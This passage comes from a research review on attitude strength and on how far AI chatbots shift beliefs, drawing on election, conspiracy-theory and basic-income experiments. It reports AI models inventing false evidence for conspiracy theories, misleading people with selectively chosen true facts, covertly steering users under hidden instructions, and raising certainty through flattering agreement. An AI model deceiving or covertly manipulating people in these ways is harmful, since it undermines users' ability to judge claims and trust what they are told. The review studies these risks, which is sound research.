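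Neither study fully isolates the effect of knowledge. Broockman and Kalla compared messages about different candidates, and voters' feelings about Biden and Trump differed in more ways than how much they knew about each. A cleaner test would teach a random half of participants about a subject, then give everyone the same persuasive message. Albarracin and Shavitt describe experiments similar to the teaching step, in which lessons on how global warming works greatly changed people's beliefs about it. They consider this simpler than changing attitudes to other groups or to health. Nobody then tried to change the new beliefs, so the experiments do not show how firmly people held them.

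### When certainty makes an attitude easier to change

In some experiments, people who were more certain of their attitudes changed them more. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008), in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, explain this with the amplification hypothesis, which holds that certainty strengthens an attitude's existing tendency to resist or yield to persuasion. Greater certainty would therefore make a one-sided attitude more resistant and an ambivalent one easier to change.

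In one experiment in *An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Clarkson, 2009), participants read about a stranger. Some read information that was all of one kind, and others read a mixture of good and bad, which made them ambivalent. The information came from a source with either high or low credibility, and participants were more certain of their attitudes when the source was credible. They then received a persuasive message about the same person. Among participants with one-sided attitudes, the less certain ones changed more, but among ambivalent participants, the more certain ones did. A second experiment, using reviews of a new department store, produced the same pattern.

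Participants in these experiments had formed their attitudes toward a person or a store only minutes earlier, and had no stake in either. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, looked for the same pattern in attitudes that people had probably held for years. They used a telephone survey that asked 418 registered voters in Florida about abortion at the start of 1999 and again in June. About a quarter gave a different answer the second time. Voters who were more certain gave steadier answers if their views were not mixed, but less steady answers if their views were mixed.

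Their explanation is that someone with a mixed view thinks of different considerations on different days. A person who is sure that all these considerations are valid will follow whichever comes to mind, and so give different answers. This could also explain why persuasion works on such a person, since a message brings one side's considerations to mind. But the Florida survey measured change over time and contained no persuasive message, so it supports the amplification hypothesis only for stability.

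Many technical judgments could be ambivalent in this way. The official may see that a short deadline gives regulators earlier warning and that a long one gives them more accurate reports. If the official is confident of both points, a vivid story about a late warning could be very persuasive, and a week later so could a story about a mistaken report. In that case, a high certainty score would be a sign of vulnerability to persuasion.

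Certainty can also make people more open to some kinds of appeal. In two experiments, people who were certain of an attitude based on feelings were, compared with uncertain people, more resistant to factual arguments against it but more open to emotional ones. The reverse held for attitudes based on facts. Petty, Siev and Briñol draw on such research to argue that some techniques work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. But matching a message to people's reasons for holding an attitude doesn't always make it more persuasive. In research that Wood reports, matched messages made people examine the content more closely, which helped only if the arguments were good.

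### Groups that move in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that when groups with different starting positions receive the same information, they usually move in the same direction and by similar amounts. An article in favour of a policy, for example, tends to make both supporters and opponents slightly more favourable to it. If prior views make so little difference, it might seem that strong attitudes do not resist persuasion.

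In the formula above, parallel movement is not what one would expect. A regulator who starts at 60 with a standard deviation of 25 moves by about 6 points toward a message at 80, while one who starts at 30 moves by 14. But that formula is for messages that recommend a number. When a message is evidence for or against a claim that is either true or false, Bayes' rule takes another form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

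The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the ratio is 2, someone who gave the claim a 20 percent chance has odds of 1 to 4, which double to 2 to 4, or a 33 percent chance. Someone who gave it 60 percent has odds of 3 to 2, which double to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The first person moves 13 points and the second 15, although they started on opposite sides of 50 percent. The movement shrinks only near the ends of the scale, so someone who starts at 95 percent goes up by just 2 points.

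People with different views would thus move in parallel if they agreed about how good a piece of evidence is. Parallel movement conflicts with the finding that committed people judge evidence in favour of their own side, but it is compatible with the idea that weakly held beliefs move more, because Coppock's groups start from different views without necessarily holding them more or less firmly. Democrats and Republicans disagree about many policies, but each party includes people who have thought hard about a policy and people who have barely heard of it.

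Suppose half the members of each party have weak views on a policy and would move 12 points after reading an article, while the other half have firm views and would move 2. Both parties would move 7 points on average, so comparing the parties would not reveal that people with weak views moved six times as far as people with firm ones. Researchers would have to measure attitude strength within each party and compare the people who scored high and low.

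Coppock's evidence weighs against the idea that persuasion pushes opponents further away. If people with firm views regularly moved away from a message, a group with many such people should sometimes move away on average. A single person moving away is weak evidence for the idea, because answers also change by chance. In DeAngelis's experiment, 21 of the 72 students who read the message and completed both ratings moved away from the position they thought it supported, but the average rating still shifted toward higher fees.

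### Using the indicators to predict resistance

Importance is the most consistent of the self-reported indicators. People who care about an issue change their attitudes less in response to opposing evidence, and in the British study of COVID-19 habits, importance was also the best predictor of which attitudes lasted. Certainty helps predict resistance mainly when a researcher also knows whether the attitude is one-sided. The effect of knowledge depends on the message, particularly on whether it contains anything the person has not already considered. These results are a better guide to who is easier to persuade than to how large the difference is, because the studies used different scales and few compared people with strong and weak attitudes after the same message.

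The official and the colleague from the earlier example had the same combined score for their belief in a 72-hour deadline, but the research suggests they would respond differently to an argument against it. The official has little reason to defend the deadline and would find nearly any competent argument new. High certainty would make the official harder to persuade only if the official saw no merit in a longer deadline. The colleague, who cares more but is less certain, would probably argue back more, but good evidence could still change the colleague's mind, especially if the colleague cared more about being right than about winning the argument.

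## What experiments show about AI and beliefs of different strength

Some experiments show how far AI moves people with weak beliefs and people with strong ones, though they usually measure strength only by how extreme a belief is. Others show how far AI moves people on issues where their views probably differ in strength, such as a presidential election and a state ballot measure.

### Weak and strong beliefs in one experiment

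Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 American adults to each judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. For each item, participants set a slider between 0 and 100, read a short AI response and set the slider again. The slider measured how likely they thought a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion. They could not choose 50, so everyone had to take a side.

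A belief counted as weak if it started within 25 points of the midpoint. Weak beliefs moved further toward the AI's position than strong ones, and people with weak beliefs changed sides more often. Both results fit the prediction that persuasion moves weakly held beliefs more, but both may partly result from measuring strength by distance from the midpoint.

A person who starts near the midpoint of the scale needs a smaller shift to change sides. If a response lowers everyone's rating by 12 points, a person who starts at 55 ends at 43 and changes sides, but a person who starts at 85 ends at 73 and does not. Strong beliefs also have less room to move when the AI agrees with them, because they are already near the end of the scale. The AI agreed with participants' first answers in 63 percent of the factual trials and half of the opinion trials. The trials in which it disagreed would give a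 fairer comparison, because people with strong beliefs had plenty of room to move.

In 19 percent of all trials, participants moved away from the AI's position, sometimes because they had misread which side it was on. Both the misreading and the movement away were more common when the initial belief was weak. Weak beliefs may therefore change partly at random, like the survey answers that Converse studied, and a persuader cannot direct that part of the change.

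Participants moved an average of 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. This is poor evidence that people hold factual beliefs more weakly, because the AI always gave the right answer on the factual claims. Participants were right 63 percent of the time before they read the response and 80 percent afterwards, so some of them moved because they learned they were wrong. Many technical judgments combine fact and opinion. For example, the official can look up how often companies have missed a 72-hour deadline, but has to judge what the deadline should be.

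The way a response was written also mattered. Responses with more facts and statistics had a larger effect than brief ones. With the same content, responses in a neutral tone moved people 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. These differences were larger when people's initial beliefs were weak, so an AI's tone may have the most effect on people who are least sure of their views.

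### Elections and policy issues

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters in three countries to talk with an AI that supported one of two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the United States, where the candidates were Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, the two groups ended 2.9 points apart. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

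In an American experiment, Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris after talking with an AI that supported her, while Harris supporters moved just over two points toward Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. These shifts are large for a political campaign. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

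American voters may have moved less because their views were firmer. A statistical model based mainly on participants' first ratings explained 94 percent of the variation in their second ratings in the United States, compared with 79 percent in Canada and Poland. But this comparison is partly circular, because an AI that changes people's minds also makes their second ratings harder to predict.

The conversations also differed between countries. In Canada and Poland, the AI discussed the policy issue each participant had called most important. In the United States, it discussed either the candidates' policies or their personalities, and it was more persuasive when it discussed policies. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some of the AIs not to use facts or evidence, which cut the gap between the groups to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the AI had no more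 effect in Poland than the ordinary version had in the United States, so the content of a conversation can matter as much as the electorate.

The effects were large when the AI discussed each person's most important issue, even though earlier research found that people resist changing attitudes they consider important. These findings are compatible because the participants cared about the issue, and the AI changed their view of a candidate. Someone who cares deeply about housing may respond strongly to a new fact about which candidate would build more homes. Likewise, the official's concern for AI safety would not make the belief in a 72-hour deadline harder to change, and might make the official more responsive to an argument that a 15-day deadline is safer.

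Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effects were roughly 10 to 14 points, several times those in the American presidential experiment. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes the measure as less polarised along party lines than the presidential race. Voters probably had weaker views on the measure too, but the researchers did not choose the two topics to differ only in how strongly voters held their views.

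People can be persuaded even on familiar subjects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested AI on two of the best-known subjects in American politics, immigration and the minimum wage. In their first experiment, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who thought illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a short video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, AI arguments against an increase to $15 an hour had an effect of 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a human advertisement.

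In a study by Velez and colleagues, a single AI conversation about universal basic income, a low-salience issue, had an effect equivalent to 21 percentage points. If salience were a good guide to how far AI can move opinion, that effect should have been much larger than the one on immigrants' tuition. The two studies used different questions and samples, so the comparison is only rough. People may also have firm views on immigration without having thought about tuition fees.

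### Information density

Lin and colleagues' AIs were less persuasive when they avoided facts, which fits a wider pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or supply facts and evidence. They also measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in each conversation. The instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in the persuasive effect.

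One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Instructions to appeal to moral values, or to draw out the person's own views before arguing, were less effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across all their conditions.

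Knowledge could protect people less against persuasion when a message is dense with information. Someone who has followed a debate for years has already heard most of the arguments that would fit in an advertisement, but is more likely to find something new among 25 claims. An AI may need fewer claims to shift a weakly held belief, because two or three could all be new to the person.

The claims do not have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told GPT-4o to supply information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the false claims did not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

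Telling a model to supply information does not always make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave four models the instruction Hackenburg and colleagues had used. It slightly increased the estimated effects of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, but reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

### Why 707 issues cannot simply be ranked

Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 political issues, but the small number of participants per issue makes it hard to rank the issues by persuasive effect and check whether the obscure ones are at the top. Their second and third experiments used 697 issues, with an average of about 40 participants per issue in one and 28 in the other.

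Suppose 40 people discuss each issue, half of them in a control group, and individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. The margin of error for each issue's effect is then about plus or minus 12 points. If every issue had a true effect of 9 points, about 17 of the 697 would still show an effect above 21 points by chance, and a similar number would show one below −3. Someone who looked only at the largest effects might invent a reason why opinions on those 17 issues were so easy to move.

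People who discussed the same issue also talked with different models under different instructions, which would make a ranking even less reliable. Grouping the issues would work better. If researchers split the second experiment's 27,605 participants into a half with firmer views and a half with weaker views, they could detect a difference of about one point between the halves under the same assumptions.

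Before the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their attitude and how important the issue was to them, and also measured their political knowledge. Using this information to personalise the AI's arguments added only about 0.4 points to the persuasive effect. Breaking the effect down by confidence or importance could be one of the best available tests of whether AI moves weak beliefs more, but none of the analyses listed in their supplement does this.

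### When the firmest beliefs move most

For *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims that fraud had affected the 2020 American presidential election, and had an AI fact-check the claim each person described. These conversations reduced belief more than a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The people with the strongest initial beliefs changed most, which is close to the opposite of the prediction. In the conspiracy study that Itzchakov and Haddock describe, belief fell whether it had started out strong or weak.

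Regression to the mean could explain some of this, because answers that were extreme partly by chance tend to return toward the average. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, the control group's first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.94. At that correlation, a person who starts 30 points above the average should drift back by only about 2 points.

Lin and colleagues found a drift of similar size. Among Canadian supporters of Mark Carney who talked with a pro-Carney AI, those who had rated their likelihood of voting at 100 lowered their rating by 1.2 points, while those who started below 100 raised theirs by 5.4 points. The first group's ratings could only stay the same or fall, so the AI probably did not discourage them from voting.

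A drift of one or two points is too small to explain large changes in belief, and researchers can remove its effect by comparing people in the treatment and control groups whose first answers were equally extreme. Drift could matter more for technical judgments. If the correlation between two answers to an unfamiliar technical question were 0.6, the person who started 30 points above the average would drift back by 12 points without hearing any argument.

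Room to move is probably a more important explanation. Suppose an AI argues that a claim is false, so that its position is 0 on a scale of belief, and each person moves some share of the way there:

shift = share moved × (AI's position − starting position)

The share moved is the weight of advice, with the AI's position as the advice. The table uses invented numbers to show why points can mislead.

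| Starting belief | Share moved | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 12 |
| 95 | 20% | 19 |
| 95 | 15% | 14 |

A person whose belief falls 15 percent from a starting score of 95 loses about 14 points, while a person whose belief falls 20 percent from 60 loses 12. The first person is more resistant but still loses more points. The strongest election deniers could therefore have changed most in points without being any easier to persuade.

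*The AI's Poker Face* provides some support for this formula. In two of the three versions of the AI, people who initially disagreed with it changed their views more. Each extra point of initial distance added about a quarter of a point to the shift in one version and an eighth in the other. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same tendency, with an average effect of 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed.

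The results of Lin and colleagues' experiment on a psychedelics measure depend heavily on whether shifts are expressed in points or shares. The researchers analysed strong opponents, strong supporters and everyone else separately. The AI argued against the views of the strong opponents and strong supporters, and the researchers compared each group with a control group to remove the effect of regression to the mean. For everyone else, they compared an AI that argued for the measure with one that argued against it, and the two groups ended 22.7 points apart. If the AI was equally persuasive in both directions, it moved these people by about 11 points each way.

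| Starting view | Participants | Effect of the AI in points | Approximate share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | 14.8 | 15% |
| Less extreme | 193 | about 11 | 23% |
| Strong supporters | 209 | 5.6 | 6% |

The shares in the last column are rough estimates that assume starting positions of 0, 50 and 100. Strong opponents moved the most points, but people with less extreme views moved a larger share of the distance, as the prediction about weak beliefs implies.

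The strong opponents also appear to have moved much more than the strong supporters, though both groups started at an end of the scale. The margin of error for the opponents runs from about 6 to 24 points, so the true difference may be small. If the difference is real, extremity alone is a poor measure of how firmly these people held their views. Supporters, for example, may have thought more about psychedelics than opponents had.

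Weaker beliefs do not always shift more, even after allowing for how much room each person has to move. In the earlier conspiracy study, strong and weak believers moved about the same share of the distance toward 0. To separate strength from room to move, researchers should compare people who start from the same position but differ in how certain they are or how important the belief is to them. For example, two people might both rate a claim at 80, but one is sure and the other is guessing.

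### AI and people who are unsure

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) deliberately recruited people with weak beliefs. The 3,996 Americans in their four studies each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had to rate their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100 to take part. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Fact-checks in the first three studies rated 91 percent of the theories as false.

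| Model | Change when told to promote the theory | Change when told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The AI could move unsure people a long way in either direction, except when the researchers required it to be accurate. The newer models generally had larger effects than GPT-4o, and also wrote about twice as much per conversation. The studies had no control group, but in earlier experiments with the same method, people who talked with the AI about something else hardly changed their beliefs.

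These results show that weak beliefs can change a lot, but not that strong ones change less, because the researchers excluded people with strong beliefs. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a conspiracy theory, participants' belief in it fell by 22 percent of its starting level, close to the 20 percent reduction among believers in the earlier study. The unsure participants were therefore not obviously easier to talk out of a conspiracy theory, though the two studies used different models and participants.

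People who were similarly unsure, all starting between 25 and 75, also responded differently depending on the theory. The gap between arguing for and against it was 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, but only 18.3 for theories about a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base. This is a reason for caution when comparing elections with ballot measures, because an AI may have better material on one subject than on another.

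People who trusted AI more changed their views more readily in either direction, while those who used it often changed them less, and political views made no reliable difference. Trust in AI was also the most important predictor in Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment. In Poland it was age, with smaller effects on older people. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that predicting whether someone will change a belief requires measuring how they regard the persuader as well as how firmly they hold the belief. For example, an official who trusts an AI tool on legal questions may accept its claims about deadlines with little checking.

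### What an instruction to be accurate changed

Costello and colleagues let the AI invent evidence in most of their studies, but in the third they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims among its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. Its effect on belief when promoting the theories fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed.

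Part of the reduction came from the 15 percent or so of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the conspiracy theory as it was told to, and often ended up arguing against it by presenting accurate information. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had only 64 percent of the effect of standard GPT-4o without the instruction.

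Some of the persuasive effect survived because an AI can mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. It can emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. An AI trying to persuade the official to abandon the 72-hour deadline could accurately describe five early incident reports that turned out to be wrong without mentioning fifty that were right, and checking each claim would not reveal the omission.

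The instruction might also have less effect on technical judgments than on conspiracy theories. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so accurate evidence for them was scarce. Accurate evidence exists for both a 3-day and a 15-day deadline, so an AI could argue truthfully for either. Costello and colleagues did not test questions of this kind.

Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against conspiracy theories in most conversations when the researchers told it to promote them, and average belief fell by 14.0 points. In the first study, misled participants had a second AI conversation that corrected the false claims, and their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, and the participants had just learned that the first AI had misled them, which would rarely happen in ordinary use.

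### How AI changes certainty

An AI can also change how firmly a person holds a belief without changing the belief itself. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people on subjects including housing, immigration and economic policy. The researchers told GPT-4 to strengthen some participants' views and weaken others', while a third group talked with it about a nonpolitical topic. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views, but the researchers found no evidence that GPT-4 could raise it.

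Participants may have gained little from the arguments for their own side because they already knew them, while some of the opposing arguments were new. Those who were already very confident also had little room to become more so. Either explanation would make the result less likely to hold for an unfamiliar technical question, where people start with little confidence and have heard few arguments for any answer.

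A loss of confidence could make later persuasion easier, as it did in the experiments by Petrocelli and colleagues. An AI might therefore weaken the official's belief in human control in one conversation without moving the stated position from 95, then change that position in a later conversation. To test this, researchers would have to compare people who had both conversations with people who had only the second.

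AI did raise certainty in some of Wu and colleagues' trials. For factual claims, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how probable a claim was. After reading the AI's responses, they gave more answers near the two ends of the scale, which meant they were more certain. The change was smaller for opinions. Across all trials, 29 percent of responses strengthened a belief that the AI agreed with. The AI's responses were short, mostly one-off answers to questions that participants may never have considered before, which could explain why they raised certainty when GPT-4's political conversations did not.

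Agreement alone can also make people more certain, as it did in the experiment on students' views of a university policy. An AI that flatters users by agreeing with them might have the same effect. If the official asked such an assistant whether 72 hours is the right deadline, its agreement could make the official more certain without providing any good reason.

People may also prefer an AI that supports what they are inclined to believe. In Costello and colleagues' first study, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy theory they had named than when it argued against it. The researchers suggest this may be because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible. The AI's claims were more than twice as likely to be false when it argued for the theories, but participants did not consider it more biased.

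### Arguing back less

Counterarguing is one of the main ways people defend strong attitudes, and they may do less of it with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that argued against their initial position. Some participants believed they were talking with an AI, and others believed they were talking with a person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less, and the AI persuaded them more.

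This seems to be because people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said it had either no real opinions or fixed ones. When another person disagrees with us, we often defend our position partly in the hope of winning them over. Participants made fewer objections without that hope.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to conclude that AI and human persuaders differ in overall persuasiveness, and results varied widely between studies. Tomaino's experiments make a narrower comparison because they varied only what participants believed about their partner, while in other studies the human and the AI also wrote different messages.

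If people argue back less with AI in general, the effect should be greatest for strong attitudes. Staying silent removes a defence from someone with ten good objections to reducing human control, but changes nothing for someone with no objections to a 15-day deadline. The difference in how easily weak and strong beliefs shift would then be smaller when the persuader is an AI, which could help explain why some firm beliefs about conspiracies and election fraud shifted so readily.

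Tomaino's example is a poor test of that idea because few people have strong views on when to exercise. Someone discussing abortion might argue with a chatbot at length, even if they don't expect to change its mind. People who don't argue back may also still be thinking of objections that they don't type.

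## Whether the persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a subject the researchers have chosen. Outside an experiment, someone who has never thought about incident reporting is unlikely to raise it with a chatbot, however easily the chatbot could change their mind. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading people is easier than getting their attention.

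### Receiving and accepting a message

John Zaller separated these two steps in a model he published in 1992. A message changes a person's opinion only if the person receives it, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts it:

chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Magazinnik's *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* sets out Zaller's assumptions about each step. The more a person thinks about an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. People tend to resist messages that conflict with their general outlook, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Attention to politics therefore makes people more likely to receive a message and less likely to accept an unwelcome one. The table uses invented numbers for a message that conflicts with people's values.

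| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Acceptance should therefore be high and reception low on a low-salience issue. Most people couldn't say which of their values a 72-hour deadline serves, so they have little reason to reject an argument for a 15-day one, but they are also unlikely to hear such an argument. On abortion, by contrast, nearly everyone hears arguments from both sides and knows which side they are on.

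In Zaller's model, people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind. *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (Zaller, 1992) describes persuasion as adding considerations to those a person already has. If the official has two reasons for a short deadline, one new reason for a long deadline makes up a third of the total. One new reason against human control over AI makes up less than a twentieth if the official already has twenty reasons for it.

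The model's account of reception has better support than its account of acceptance. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested both on the 1988 Canadian election, which centred on a free trade agreement with the United States. Among the third of voters who knew most about the campaign, 65 percent could state the parties' positions on ties with the United States, compared with 30 percent of the third who knew least. But the best-informed voters were no more likely than others to bring their opinion of the agreement into line with their general outlook. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that the campaign was so heated that everyone who received the parties' messages could connect them to their values. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, maintains that the core of the model still works well if researchers apply it properly.

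### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to cover both reception and acceptance. They built an AI assistant with the usual features of a commercial chatbot, such as web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants first used the assistant for four weeks, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

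| Group | People | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Eight weeks with an assistant that had hidden instructions about universal basic income |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Eight weeks with the ordinary assistant, then one openly persuasive conversation |
| Control | 1,106 | Eight weeks with the ordinary assistant |

The assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing position on basic income. It was to do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to a related topic, such as jobs or taxes.

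The researchers expected views on basic income to move easily because the issue had low salience and appealed to people in both parties. It also relates to everyday subjects such as personal finances, so the assistant had more chances to bring it up than it would have had with abortion or gun policy. AI developers may also have a motive to promote basic income, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

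Even so, the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers had expected it to mention the subject to nearly everyone in the covert group at least once, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third of them. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen a mention of basic income. The assistant raised it in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

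The covert assistant shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (margin of error from roughly zero to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks gave no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

### Why the covert effect was so small

Low exposure accounts for only part of the difference. To estimate the effect on the people the persuasion reached, Velez and colleagues divided the effect on the whole group by the share reached. They used 51 percent for that share rather than 60 because the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing for its assigned side. This gave an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The method assumes that the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never heard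 the assistant argue for its side.

The covert messages were also weaker. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. The models could persuade people, since they shifted views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate experiment with open conversations.

Receiving more persuasive messages did not seem to change people's attitudes more. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would have an opportunity to persuade each of them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but attitudes shifted no more in the first group than in the second.

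Some of the effect may have faded before the final survey. The covert assistant's effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 among people who had one in the previous seven days. The people in the 24-hour group were not randomly selected, so the higher figure may partly reflect who they were.

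The effect of covert persuasion did not vary with how far people started from the midpoint of the scale. In the open conversation, the effect was an estimated 0.078 standard deviations smaller for each point of distance, so someone at either end of the five-point scale would move about 0.16 standard deviations less than a neutral person. This fits the prediction that weak beliefs move more, but the pattern was no longer statistically reliable when the researchers left out neutral participants. Distance from the midpoint is also only a rough measure of how strongly someone holds a belief.

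On average, participants in the covert group rated the assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did on whether it was trying to persuade them, and their willingness to keep using it was 0.11 standard deviations lower. Their trust in the assistant did not fall detectably, and they sent about as many messages as the control group. For the openly persuasive chatbot, the difference on the persuasion question was 1.55 standard deviations. A company that wanted larger effects could tell its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully, but more users would probably notice.

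Velez and colleagues say ordinary use might produce even less persuasion than their study did, because they chose an easy issue, paid people to keep talking and added features that created openings for persuasion. They say it might also produce more, because they gave the assistant deliberately restrained instructions and did not train a model specifically to persuade, and because participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information.

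### How long a changed opinion lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the persuasive effect remained after a month. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found somewhat more persistence on immigration policy. An AI conversation moved people 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points of that shift, about 57 percent, remained five weeks later. A human advocate's video had almost the same effect, which faded at almost the same rate. This suggests that changes in opinion caused by AI fade much like other changes in opinion.

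Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey on basic income because the covert effect was so small, but they tracked opinions after a pilot study on social media. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant for about a week, and told the assistant either to argue covertly that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes ended 0.17 standard deviations apart. The gap was 0.10 three weeks later, 0.06 after five weeks and a statistically insignificant 0.03 after nine.

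A new opinion on a technical question might not follow the same course. People often return to an earlier opinion because friends or the news remind them of it, and few people get such reminders about reporting deadlines. But weakly held beliefs tend not to last, and the official's new preference for 15 days could fade as quickly as the old preference for 72 hours would have.

Persistence also matters less when a decision comes soon after the conversation. If the official talks with an AI in the morning and sends a recommendation in the afternoon, nearly all of the effect remains. The recommendation stays in the file even if the official later has doubts.

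### Estimating the shift in a population

Exposure, effect and persistence combine into a rough estimate of how far AI would move average opinion in a group:

expected shift = share exposed × effect when exposed × share that lasts

The table applies this to four cases, with effects in standard deviations. The share of each effect that lasts a month is set at 39 percent, the middle of Hackenburg and colleagues' range.

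| Case | Share exposed | Effect when exposed | Shift after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has one open conversation | 100% | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Users are paid to raise the subject with a covert assistant | 100% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| A covert assistant waits for openings | 51% | 0.068 | 0.01 |
| An advertisement invites people to chat | 0.9% | 0.36 | 0.001 |

The last case uses an exposure rate from Chen and colleagues, who ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, about 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The case takes its effect from the open conversation about basic income, but people who click on an advertisement may pay less attention than survey participants.

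Combining these numbers gives only a rough estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persistence among British participants who had long, fact-filled conversations, and the effect of a passing remark may fade faster. The figure of 0.068 already includes some fading, because part of the covert group had heard the arguments weeks before the final survey, so the calculation counts that fading twice. Standard deviations from different questions and samples are also not fully comparable. Still, for the social media pilot, the estimate of 0.07 falls between the gaps the researchers measured after three and five weeks.

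Multiplying averages also assumes that the people a message reaches are as persuadable as everyone else. Velez and colleagues expect that most users who bring up politics with a chatbot follow it closely, and that such people are harder to persuade. If so, the true shift would be smaller than the formula gives. These errors could easily double or halve an estimate, but they are unlikely to close the gap between 0.14 and 0.001.

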